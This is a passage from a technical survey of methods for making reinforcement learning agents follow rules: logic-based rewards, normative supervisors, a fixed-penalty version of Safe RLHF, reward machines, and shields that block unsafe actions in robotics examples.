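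*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) added a loop in which the robot's own best attempts replace the original demonstrations and produce a new reward. The table compares the number of demonstrations it used for four simulated robot-arm tasks with the numbers other methods used.

| Task | With formulas | Inverse reinforcement learning | Direct imitation |
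|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Reach a surgical needle | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick up and place a cube | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Open a door | 5 | 16 | 100 |

The robot placed the cube correctly in 96% of tests and opened the door in every test, although one of the five cube demonstrations and two of the five door demonstrations had failed. The comparison with other methods is loose because their figures come from separate papers. One of those methods also managed both tasks with as few as four demonstrations, though its learning was less stable on the door. More importantly, the demonstrations came from an agent trained on a detailed reward written by an expert, so the experiments don't show that the method works where nobody can write such a reward.

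The 2023 method uses these formulas to score attempts, not to constrain them. Each attempt's score is the sum of its margins minus $\lambda$ times the sum of their pairwise differences. Margins of 3, 0 and 1 have the same sum as margins of 2, 1 and 1, but their differences add up to 6 instead of 2, so the more balanced attempt scores higher. An attempt that violates a requirement can still outscore one that meets them all. Suppose margins run from −1 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A delivery that is very fast (1) but clips the stairwell (−0.1) scores 0.35, while one that meets both requirements by 0.1 scores 0.2. The hospital should therefore also enforce the stairwell rule as a constraint.

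### Norms with exceptions and norms learned from examples

Social and legal norms are harder to state than "stay out of the stairwell", partly because they have exceptions. A driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, and someone has to define "proceed" and "safe". Some versions of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, are designed for such norms. In *defeasible* deontic logic, one rule can override another, and further rules define what counts as, for example, proceeding.

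Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, connects such a logic to a learning agent through a "normative supervisor". At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into logical statements, and a theorem prover checks whether the chosen action is forbidden. If it is, the agent receives a punishment in a second reward, separate from its task reward.

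Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and can sometimes eat a ghost for extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, defined eating a person as not benevolent, and counted eating a blue ghost as eating a person. The supervisor could punish forbidden actions during training, block them during play, or both.

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
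|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Punishment in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Blocking during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy it could no longer carry out. Punishment taught it a better strategy but left about a sixth of the violations. Using both worked best, which is a good reason to train a policy under the rules that will apply in use. When Neufeld added one norm that permitted eating the blue ghost, the trained agent's results returned to exactly what they were without norms. A norm written this way is easy to revise, although the agent has to train again.

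Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't matter, but this result is of limited use because the agent combines the two rewards either by strict ranking or with a separate weight, which still has to be large enough. The supervisor also handles second-best behaviour badly. Suppose the robot must turn back at the stairwell door and, if it doesn't, must at least sound its horn. The supervisor would punish the robot equally for going ahead with or without sounding the horn, so the robot would have no reason to sound it.

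When nobody has written the norm down, the system has to learn it from behaviour. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used a larger Pac-Man maze and showed the agent 100 games by a player that avoided eating ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time. From these games the agent inferred a reward with a large penalty for eating ghosts. It trained one policy on this reward and another on the ordinary score, and an "orchestrator" chose which policy acted at each step.

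The orchestrator gave the norm a weight from 0 to 1. Below 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. This is the same kind of jump as in the robot example, and the designer still had to find it even though the norm was learned from examples. At moderate weights, the orchestrator used the norm-following policy whenever a ghost was edible and the score-maximising policy otherwise.

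An observer can see which policy is acting at any moment, which helps in finding out why a rule failed, but the reasons for a policy's individual moves remain hidden. The experiment was also easier than learning a real social norm, because the researchers had given the agent only four features to consider, including the number of ghosts eaten. If the relevant feature had been missing, the agent could have learned a spurious substitute.

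### A fixed penalty for a language model

The same constrained problem appears in language models, with "the response is safe" as the rule and a neural network as its detector. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, and adjusts a multiplier to keep the average cost below a threshold. Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is too high:

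$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi)\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost minus the threshold.

They also train the cost model differently. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons between answers, and comparing two harmless answers pushes the score of one of them towards "harmful". Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. This objection is sound, because a threshold needs a fixed zero point and comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The new cost model is a version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe.

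The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the penalty. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the penalised objective, $v$ the amount by which its average cost exceeds the threshold, and $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the threshold. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective,

$$J_R(\hat\pi) - \lambda v \geq J_R(\pi^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \leq \frac{J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*)}{\lambda}$$

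A large enough $\lambda$ therefore makes the excess as small as the designer likes. By the theorem, $\lambda = R_{\max}/\epsilon$ is enough to keep the excess at or below $\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This is correct if rewards are never negative. If they can be negative, the difference in reward can reach $2R_{\max}$, so $\lambda$ has to be twice as large. For rewards between −10 and 10 and an excess of at most 0.01, $\lambda$ would be 2,000.

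The certificate applies only to the exact optimum, which training approximates, and it leaves out the drift penalty that Pandit and colleagues add in practice. They also choose $\lambda$ by trying several values instead of using the bound. The guarantee covers only the average cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 30 answers in 1,000 have a cost of 0.95 and the rest have a cost of 0.02, the average is 0.048, which passes a threshold of 0.05.

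The theorem also assumes that the cost model's scores are correct. On 1,000 test prompts, the cost model passed 898 of the trained policy's answers as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those (6%) unsafe. No value of $\lambda$ can remove these errors, because the penalty doesn't apply to answers the cost model passes. Safe RLHF's cost model had a similar error rate, with 13 unsafe answers among the 230 it passed, but it rejected at least 625 answers that the experts considered safe. The new cost model is better for training because it passes far more of the safe answers.

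The evidence that the policy itself is safer is mixed. On 120 new prompts designed to get around safeguards, it gave 14 unsafe answers and the Safe RLHF policy gave 98. But the new cost model scored the answers, and the new policy had been trained to produce answers that this model scores as safe. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new policy's answers for harmlessness 59% of the time against Safe RLHF, counting ties as half, but only 51–52% against two other methods. Since the new policy differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, the 59% doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

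## Reward machines with learned parts

A designer who sets a fixed penalty for breaking a rule has to guess how much learned score the robot could gain by breaking it. A reward machine can remove the need to guess by giving the learned score only after the robot has done what the rule requires.

### What the machine pays

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine with five parts. It has a finite set $U$ of non-terminal states, a starting state $u_0$ in $U$, and a separate set $F$ of terminal states, which end the task. The transition function $\delta_u$ maps the machine's current state and the set of propositions that are currently true to its next state. The function $\delta_r$ gives each state a reward function $r(s,a,s')$, which scores one environment step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. Their original version gave each transition its own reward function, and any machine of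 that form has an equivalent in the newer one. A *simple* reward machine gives each transition a fixed number instead of a reward function.

The robot's machine is easier to read with the rewards on the transitions. If several rows apply, the stairwell row takes priority.

| Machine state | Labels | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *no medicine* | *medicine* | *carrying* | 0 |
| *no medicine* | *ward* without *medicine* | *failed* | 0 |
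| *carrying* | *ward* and *medicine* | *delivered* | Learned score of the route |
| *no medicine* or *carrying* | *stairs* | *failed* | 0 |
| *no medicine* or *carrying* | Anything else | No change | 0 |

Route B ends in *failed* and earns nothing, although its learned score is 7. Without the stairwell row, route A would come first with 9, because the robot arrives with the medicine. With that row, A also earns 0 and C comes first with 5. Even when the reward is given only on delivery, the specification therefore has to include every rule that matters.

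A zero for failure deters the robot only if every acceptable delivery scores above zero. Comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point, so every score could be 6 points lower and still fit them equally well. C would then score −1, and the robot would get more reward by failing or staying in its charging station. The designer has to shift the scores so that even a mediocre delivery scores above zero.

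A score for a whole route also doesn't fit a reward function that depends on a single step. Awarding the score in parts along the way is risky. If route A had already earned 6 points when the robot reached the stairwell, the robot would keep them and A would still beat C. The designer can instead store the running total as part of the world state and award all of it on delivery, but then the robot gets no feedback until the end of the trip.

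### Reusing each experience

Ordinary reinforcement learning can train on the pairs of world state and machine state described earlier. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in world state $s$ and machine state $u$. After each step it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ and $u'$ are the states that follow.

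This uses each step only once. But the algorithm has the whole machine, so it can work out the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from any other machine state $\bar u$. With counterfactual updates, the algorithm does this for each $\bar u$ after every step and adjusts $q(s,\bar u,a)$ by the same rule.

Suppose an agent must bring coffee to an office but arrives without any. Ordinary Q-learning learns only that going to the office is a poor way to find coffee. If the algorithm replays the step as if the reward machine were in the state for having coffee, the step completes the task, so the agent learns the way to the office before it has picked up any coffee. With a table of value estimates, this method converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

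The hospital robot would gain less from replay because its delivery transition requires *ward* and *medicine* at the same time. An empty-handed visit to the ward therefore earns no reward, even when the algorithm replays it from *carrying*. Dropping *medicine* from the transition would make such visits useful for learning, but it would also reward a robot that left the medicine on a bench. Toro Icarte and colleagues note more generally that replay helps little if an agent can't make progress on one stage while attempting another.

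A hierarchical variant trains a small policy for each transition, such as getting from *no medicine* to *carrying*, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns faster at first, but each small policy is trained only to complete its own transition as quickly as possible. With two pharmacies, the robot would always use the nearer one, even if the other were on the way to the ward.

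Reward shaping deals with the long wait for a first reward by adding $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$ to the reward at each step, where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone. If delivery gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, *carrying* has a value of 1 and *no medicine* has a value of 0.9, and the potentials are the negatives of these values. The robot then gets an extra 0.09 for each step it stays in *no medicine*, 0.1 for each step it stays in *carrying*, and 0.9 for driving into the stairwell empty-handed. The discounted additions over a whole run total 0.9 whatever the robot does, so even the stairwell bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

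This calculation needs a fixed number on each transition, so the designer would have to use a typical learned score, such as 5, for the delivery. A poor guess may slow learning but can't change the best policy.

### The evidence for using the structure

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods on grid worlds and simulated robots. The ordinary agents also knew the reward machine's state, so the differences come from reusing experience and splitting up the task, not from having a memory.

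| Task | Ordinary learning on pairs | Counterfactual updates | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four errands in an office grid | Slowest | Soon optimal | Fast at first, then stuck below the optimum |
| Cheetah-like robot: run back and forth for 1,000 steps | No better than random after 30 million steps | 9 laps | About 6 laps |
| The same robot: reach a distant point | Worse than both others | 120 steps in some runs, unreliable | Under 90 steps |

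The robot trained with the hierarchical method ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while the one trained with counterfactual updates learned to brake before reaching it. On the last task, replaying a step from other machine states rarely produced a reward, so it helped much less. Shaping sped up ordinary and counterfactual learning on the grids but made every method worse in a world of moving coloured balls. The counterfactual method also takes more computing time, since it makes one update for each machine state at every step.

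This is good evidence that the reward machine's structure reduces the amount of experience an agent needs to learn. But the machines were handwritten, the labels were exact, and no reward came from human judgments.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function by writing each transition's condition as a formula over the raw observation. Agents trained this way did as well as those trained with existing reward-machine methods. Such a formula can define the stairwell zone by its coordinates, but nobody could write one for a camera image of the tray.

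*RLAF* (2025) reverses the usual arrangement by using an automaton instead of human reviewers to rank pairs of runs, then fitting a reward model to the rankings. This spares the designer from choosing reward values for the automaton. But the method replaces an exact rule with a network's approximation, and the network can pick up spurious cues.

### Learning the reward inside each state

*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) learns a machine from expert demonstrations and then fits a separate reward for each of its states. The algorithm searches, up to a size limit, for a machine whose state narrows the set of possible next labels as much as possible. The reward in each machine state is a weighted sum of the current labels, and standard inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights.

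In the office grid, the new method learned all four tasks with several stages, while two standard inverse reinforcement learning methods learned only to reach a single location. On a simulated two-jointed arm, with 16 demonstrations, the new method learned three of four ball-touching tasks. On the fourth, for which the correct machine has seven states, it did worse than the baselines, which used no machine. The baselines had no memory of earlier stages, so they were very unlikely to succeed on the longer tasks.

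The method isn't guaranteed to find the right machine, because its search is heuristic. For the task of delivering coffee and mail, it produced a machine with six states instead of the four needed. One transition depended on a location that the experts happened to pass on their way to the coffee. This transition encodes a spurious cue in symbolic form, like the extra rule about forks in the table-setting study.

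A hospital could avoid the search by writing the machine itself and fitting one reward model to each stage. Staff might prefer speed before the pickup and smooth driving after it, and separate models could capture that difference. However, each model would have fewer comparisons to learn from.

### Learning the machine from experience or from an expert

When nobody can write the reward machine, an agent can guess one and revise it. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which the agent trains on its current guess until an episode brings a reward that the guess didn't predict. The algorithm stores that episode and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode. Requiring the smallest machine keeps it from memorising the episodes.

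With an exact search, the policy converges to an optimal one in the limit if episodes last at least

$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1) - 1$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the number of world states and $|A|$ the number of machine states. For ten world states and four machine states, this is 10,239 steps. For a thousand world states, it is a number with more than 300 digits. The exact search is also NP-complete, so the experiments used a faster heuristic that has no convergence guarantee, with episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps.

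The method still found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps on a driving task, 150,000 on the office grid and 400,000 on a crafting grid. The two other methods had earned almost no reward on the driving task after two million steps, and on the grids they reached only 50–60% of the best reward. In one run, the final machine for the driving task differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of labels that could occur on that map, though the two might give different rewards on another map.

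The larger problem for a hospital is that the agent can learn only rules that the rewards already reflect. Something has to supply the correct reward during every delivery, so somebody must already have solved most of the specification problem. The robot would also have to enter the stairwell to learn that the stairwell is off limits.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor labels. It assumes that the learner knows how an expert chooses actions after any history. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For instance, a nurse who sometimes turns towards the pharmacy and sometimes towards the ward may be keeping track of whether they already have the medicine. A solver then looks for a machine and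 a grouping of locations into labels that together separate all such pairs of histories.

They prove that histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of world states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. With a thousand positions and four machine states, the bound is 16,000 steps, and nobody could collect every history of that length. An active version reduces the data needed by querying extensions of selected histories. The learned machine explains the expert's behaviour in that environment, but many other machines can explain it equally well, and the inferred labels have no names.

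### Learning the machine from comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents Remap, an algorithm that builds a reward machine from comparisons, the same kind of judgment used to train reward models. Remap asks a teacher which of two label sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. It represents each sequence's value as a variable and merges the variables of sequences that the teacher calls equal. It treats sequences as the same machine state if they remain equal under every continuation tried so far. A solver then picks values that fit all the answers, and the teacher checks the resulting machine. If the machine is wrong, the teacher provides a sequence that it scores incorrectly, along with the correct score, and Remap revises the machine.

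If the teacher answers consistently, Remap always finds the smallest correct machine. For a machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible output values, it needs at most $n + k - 1$ checks of a finished machine. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. On 14 grid-world tasks, a run that considered $N$ different sequences took about $0.21\,N\ln N$ comparisons.

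The robot's machine has four states, and two outputs if it only has to recognise a proper delivery. Remap would therefore need at most five checks. Three propositions can occur in eight combinations, so with counterexamples of up to five steps, the theoretical maximum is 1,044 sequences, or about 1,500 comparisons. At two minutes each, the comparisons would take about 50 hours. Roy and Huang's method needed about 16 labels, but it chose from a list of short formulas instead of building a machine from scratch.

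In the capture-the-flag study, people did badly at tasks like checking a whole machine by eye. Remap can instead have the teacher score randomly drawn sequences. To be 95% confident that the final machine misjudges at most 5% of such sequences, the robot's teacher would score 74 at the first check and 130 at the fifth, for a total of 510 over the five checks. The 5% limit applies only to the distribution the sequences are drawn from, and random strings of labels look little like real deliveries.

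Like Roy and Huang's method, Remap relies on a teacher who makes no mistakes, and it needs far more answers. A person who makes one mistake per hundred comparisons has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 1,500 right. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a hospital would do better to write the reward machine by hand and use comparisons only for the learned score.

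### Having a language model write the machine

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give a language model a task description and a picture of the environment. The model writes the reward machine, a program to detect each event, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, or a person can act as the critic instead. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, which lets it reuse what it has learned when a similar instruction appears in another task.

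Agents using reward machines written by GPT-4o solved three long grid-world tasks involving keys, locked doors and obstacles. An ordinary agent, an agent with an exploration bonus, and a language model acting directly made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent using a generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond achieved very little. On most robot-arm tasks, the machines led to higher success rates than a reward given only for finishing the task. Each result is an average of only three runs. The trained baselines also had no intermediate rewards, so these experiments don't show how the generated machines compare with handwritten ones.

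A person had to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of environments.

| Environment | Fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | No transition for dropping the key | The model added one after a person pointed out the gap |
| Find a key in rooms off a corridor | Too few intermediate rewards | A person suggested rewarding new doors or rooms |
| Robot-arm tasks | The arm grasped the object and then didn't move it | A person rescaled the rewards |

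The dropped key is the same kind of mistake as the medicine on the bench. Seven groups are too few for a reliable error rate, and GPT-4o is an old model. In a larger test, several open models wrote reward machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and one model was better at writing machines than at writing the programs that detect events. But the machines were checked only by another language model, not by a person. That model came from the same family as one of the strongest generators, so it may have missed errors they share.

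Creus Castanver and colleagues also state conditions under which intermediate rewards should leave the best policy unchanged. The rewards around any loop in the machine must not add up to more than zero, and the final reward must exceed the total reward the agent can collect without finishing. One machine, for example, gives 0.1 for picking up a key and subtracts 0.1 for losing it.

These conditions are not enough when success is uncertain. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1, and the main corridor leads to success in 95% of trips. The quiet corridor leads to success in only 90%, but it passes a door that gives a reward of 0.1 once. Both conditions hold, yet the average reward is 1.00 for the quiet corridor and 0.95 for the main one. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the rewards it adds have the same total on both routes.

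The detection programs are another obstacle outside simulations. Parac and Ardon point out that ARM-FM builds them from the environment's source code, which a hospital doesn't have. They instead use a vision-language model to label images.

### When finite memory is not enough

A finite-state machine cannot keep an unlimited count or express "return by the way you came" when the route can be any length, because it would need a different state for every possible count or route.

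*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible. Each transition depends on the machine state, the current labels and the top item, and it can remove that item or add new ones. In the paper's maze task, the machine stores each move on the way to a treasure. On the way back, each move has to reverse the top item, which the machine then removes. After left, up, up, the correct return is down, down, right.

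A stack can also handle nested tasks, such as a program that calls itself. A machine can use counters instead. One counter is less powerful than a stack, while two can in principle carry out any computation, but their values can grow enormous.

Extra memory makes learning harder, because a policy that reads the whole stack may have to learn a separate response to each possible stack. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. A policy that reads only the top item has five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the top $k$ items are enough if situations that differ only below those items have the same value and the same best actions. Retracing a route meets this condition with $k = 1$.

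The policy that read only the top item of the stack solved mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares. The policy that read the whole stack solved only the smallest, as did a policy using counters. Counterfactual updates made the counter method worse, probably because they required replaying each step for an exponential number of counter values. In a continuous world where an agent had to remember a sequence of eight items, the stack-based agent succeeded on both the smaller and the larger map. A recurrent network made progress on the smaller map but learned nothing useful on the larger one.

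A ten-minute delivery needs only limited memory, so a finite-state machine could in principle store every possible route, but it would have far too many states for anyone to write or read. The stack version of the rule has four states, but it is sensitive to labelling errors. If the detector misses one turn on the way out, the machine will reject a correct return, so the robot should record turns from its motor commands rather than from camera images.

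## Shields that block unsafe actions

A reward machine gives the robot no reward for going through the stairwell, but the robot may still go that way while it is learning, or later if training went badly. A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. Its protection depends on a model of how the surroundings respond to the robot's actions, whereas penalties and chance constraints work through the training objective, so their protection depends on how well training went.

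### Finding the states from which the robot can stay safe

A shield that blocked only the last step into the stairwell would act too late, because a fast robot can't stop at once. It also has to rule out states from which a violation may be unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat this as a game in which the robot picks actions and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The calculation starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that don't break the rule, and repeats

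$$W_{k+1} = \{\,s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\,\}$$

until no more states drop out. The remaining set is the winning region. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to stay inside it.

Suppose the robot is heading for the stairwell zone at up to three cells per step, and can change its speed by one at the start of each step. At speed 3 and two cells away, it enters the zone even if it brakes, so the first round removes that state, along with speed 2 at one cell away. The second round removes speed 3 at three cells away, because braking from there leads to speed 2 at one cell away. A robot six cells away at speed 3 is still safe, but the shield makes it slow down, because keeping its speed would take it to the removed state at three cells away. For rules about order, such as collecting the medicine before entering the ward, each state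 also includes the state of the rule's automaton.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres flow in per second. To prevent overflow, the shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The guarantee holds for any policy, during both training and use. It assumes that the model includes everything the environment can do, though the model may be coarse and may exaggerate dangers. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the construction treats the game as won and the shield stops blocking anything. A newly polished floor that doubles the braking distance could have this effect, so a hospital would want a separate alarm for events that the model excludes.

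### Restricting choices or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions at each step, and the training algorithm must be able to use that list. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. This works with any training algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. The policy can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one.

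Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without shields on four kinds of task.

| Task | Rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | Don't hit walls or another moving agent; in one grid, also don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | Don't hit a wall | No crashes; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training |
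| Submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is plenty | No violations, same score |
| Water tank | Don't overflow, run dry or switch the valve too often | Same final performance, reached sooner |

The shields for the grids, car and tank each took two seconds or less to compute. In the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. Agents that submitted a single action or were penalized learned a worse path.

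These results are encouraging, but the rules were simple and the conditions favourable. The grid models were exact, and the submarine's shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. The hospital's shield would depend on the same imperfect detectors as its reward machine, so a wrong label would make the shield look up the wrong state.

### Allowing a small risk

If a crowd could push the robot into the stairwell zone from any corridor, an absolute shield would keep it at its charging station, so a designer can set a limit on risk instead. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a tool that calculates for each action

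$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield allows the action if its risk is within the limit. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

Suppose the hospital decides that the robot may cross the stairwell zone but must not fall down the stairs, and sets the limit at 0.01. The other routes carry no risk of a fall.

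| Model's risk for the shortcut | Rules in the shield | Routes left, with learned scores | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Falls | B (7), C (5), D (4) | B |
| 0.02 | Falls, and no ward without medicine | C (5), D (4) | C |
| 0.005 | Falls, and no ward without medicine | A (9), C (5), D (4) | A |

In the first row, the shield works as designed, but the patient gets no medicine. The shield blocks the route the reward model scores highest, so the robot takes the one with the next-highest score. The shield hasn't corrected the reward, which still ranks speed above everything else. In the last row, the shield allows the shortcut. If the shortcut's true risk of a fall is 0.02, a robot making 200 deliveries a day will fall about four times a day, even though every action passes the shield's check.

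Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. If a robot takes 30 steps along the edge of the stairs, each with an independent 1% risk of a fall, it will fall on 26% of trips. In Pranger and Könighofer's test on a slippery cliff beside lava, agents with shields set to limits of 1% and 0.1% still fell in a few times during training, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout.

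Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of the usual kind can keep total risk within a limit without blocking some acceptable behaviour. Their proof applies to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models of acting under uncertainty. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two floors with equal probability, and each floor has a shortcut with a 2% risk of a fall. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one floor has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes both has a risk of 2%, which exceeds it. When the robot proposes taking the first floor's shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the second floor. Allowing both shortcuts would therefore permit a policy that exceeds the limit, while blocking either one would interfere with an acceptable policy.

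Heck and colleagues build the shield from records of what the policy tries to do. The shield starts out strict, and they let it allow one more recorded choice at a time, keeping each addition only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one needs. Each cell in the table shows the probability of a violation and the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed, for policies trained only for reward.

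| Task and limit | No shield | Absolute shield | Limit per action | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, allows 77% | 47.9%, allows all | 1.0%, allows 79% |
| Small drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, allows 21% | 24.0%, allows all | 20.0%, allows 66% |
| Large drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16% | 13.9%, allows 92% | 20.0%, allows 74% |

The per-action limit had no effect in the first two tasks. In the third, it did better than the new shield on both measures, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

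*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by having the policy output, along with each action, a risk budget for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget, and each must be at least the smallest risk achievable from its state. In the lift example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.01 and can assign 0.02 to the first floor and 0 to the second. The shield then blocks the second shortcut.

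This method keeps the total risk within the limit during and after training if the designer knows the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions. The shielded agent stayed within the limit in all six test environments, which had up to about 100,000 states and limits from 0.1% to 5%. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly where the direct route led into lava. It earned more reward than two methods that enforce the limit through the training objective, one of which uses a multiplier.

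### Estimating the model from data

A hospital usually has to estimate such probabilities. Suppose engineers test the shortcut 100 times in a simulator, and its true risk is 0.02. They have a 40% chance of seeing at most one fall, estimating the risk at 0.01 or less, and allowing the shortcut.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval and has the shield assume the worst probabilities within it. For example, five falls in 1,000 tests give an estimated risk of 0.005, but the 95% interval extends to almost 0.012, so the shield blocks the shortcut. With 100 falls in 20,000 tests, the interval ends at about 0.006, and the shield allows the shortcut. The actual intervals have to be wider, because the 5% chance of error is shared across all the transitions in the model.

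The guarantee therefore holds with 95% confidence, provided the engineers have a simulator in which they can try every action in every safety-relevant state. They also need to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. Without that knowledge, no number of tests can rule out a rare transition. The intervals will be wrong if the simulator misrepresents the hospital's floors or crowds.

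These shields met the required safety level in tests on two versions each of three environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. Shields built from simple estimates often did not when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval-based shields earned lower reward when data were scarce, and in one environment the smallest samples left the intervals too wide to build a shield. The measurements are weak evidence because each used 15 episodes in each of three runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 6%, so the case for the method depends mostly on the proof.

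When the robot sees only camera images, listing the states isn't practical. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) instead trains a neural network to predict what will happen next. At each step, the shield simulates several futures and hands control to a cautious backup policy if too many of them break the safety rule. In simulated navigation tasks, this led to far fewer violations than other safety methods. But the safety guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are accurate and the backup policy has finished learning, and neither is likely early in training.

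### People nearby and deadlines

For a robot arm working beside a person, a shield can rely on assumed physical limits instead of probabilities. The shield in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) guarantees that the arm stops completely before anyone can touch it. The policy chooses a target five times a second, and the shield checks the movement 250 times a second. The shield allows the next small step only if the arm could still stop in time afterwards. If stopping takes 0.2 seconds and a hand can move at 2 m/s, the shield has to assume the hand could be anywhere within 40 cm of its current position.

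In simulation, the arm had to reach random positions while a recorded person worked at the same table. About 20% of episodes ended in a dangerous collision without the shield, and none did with it. Both versions reached the target about 65% of the time. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits. When the person stood in the direct path, the shielded arm learned to go around them, but the unshielded arm never did and still hit them in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

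The guarantee assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s, that sensors locate the person's joints within a known error, and that the motors follow the planned path exactly. The experiments used one recording with varied starting positions and times, so they give little evidence of how often the shield would stop the arm in a busy room.

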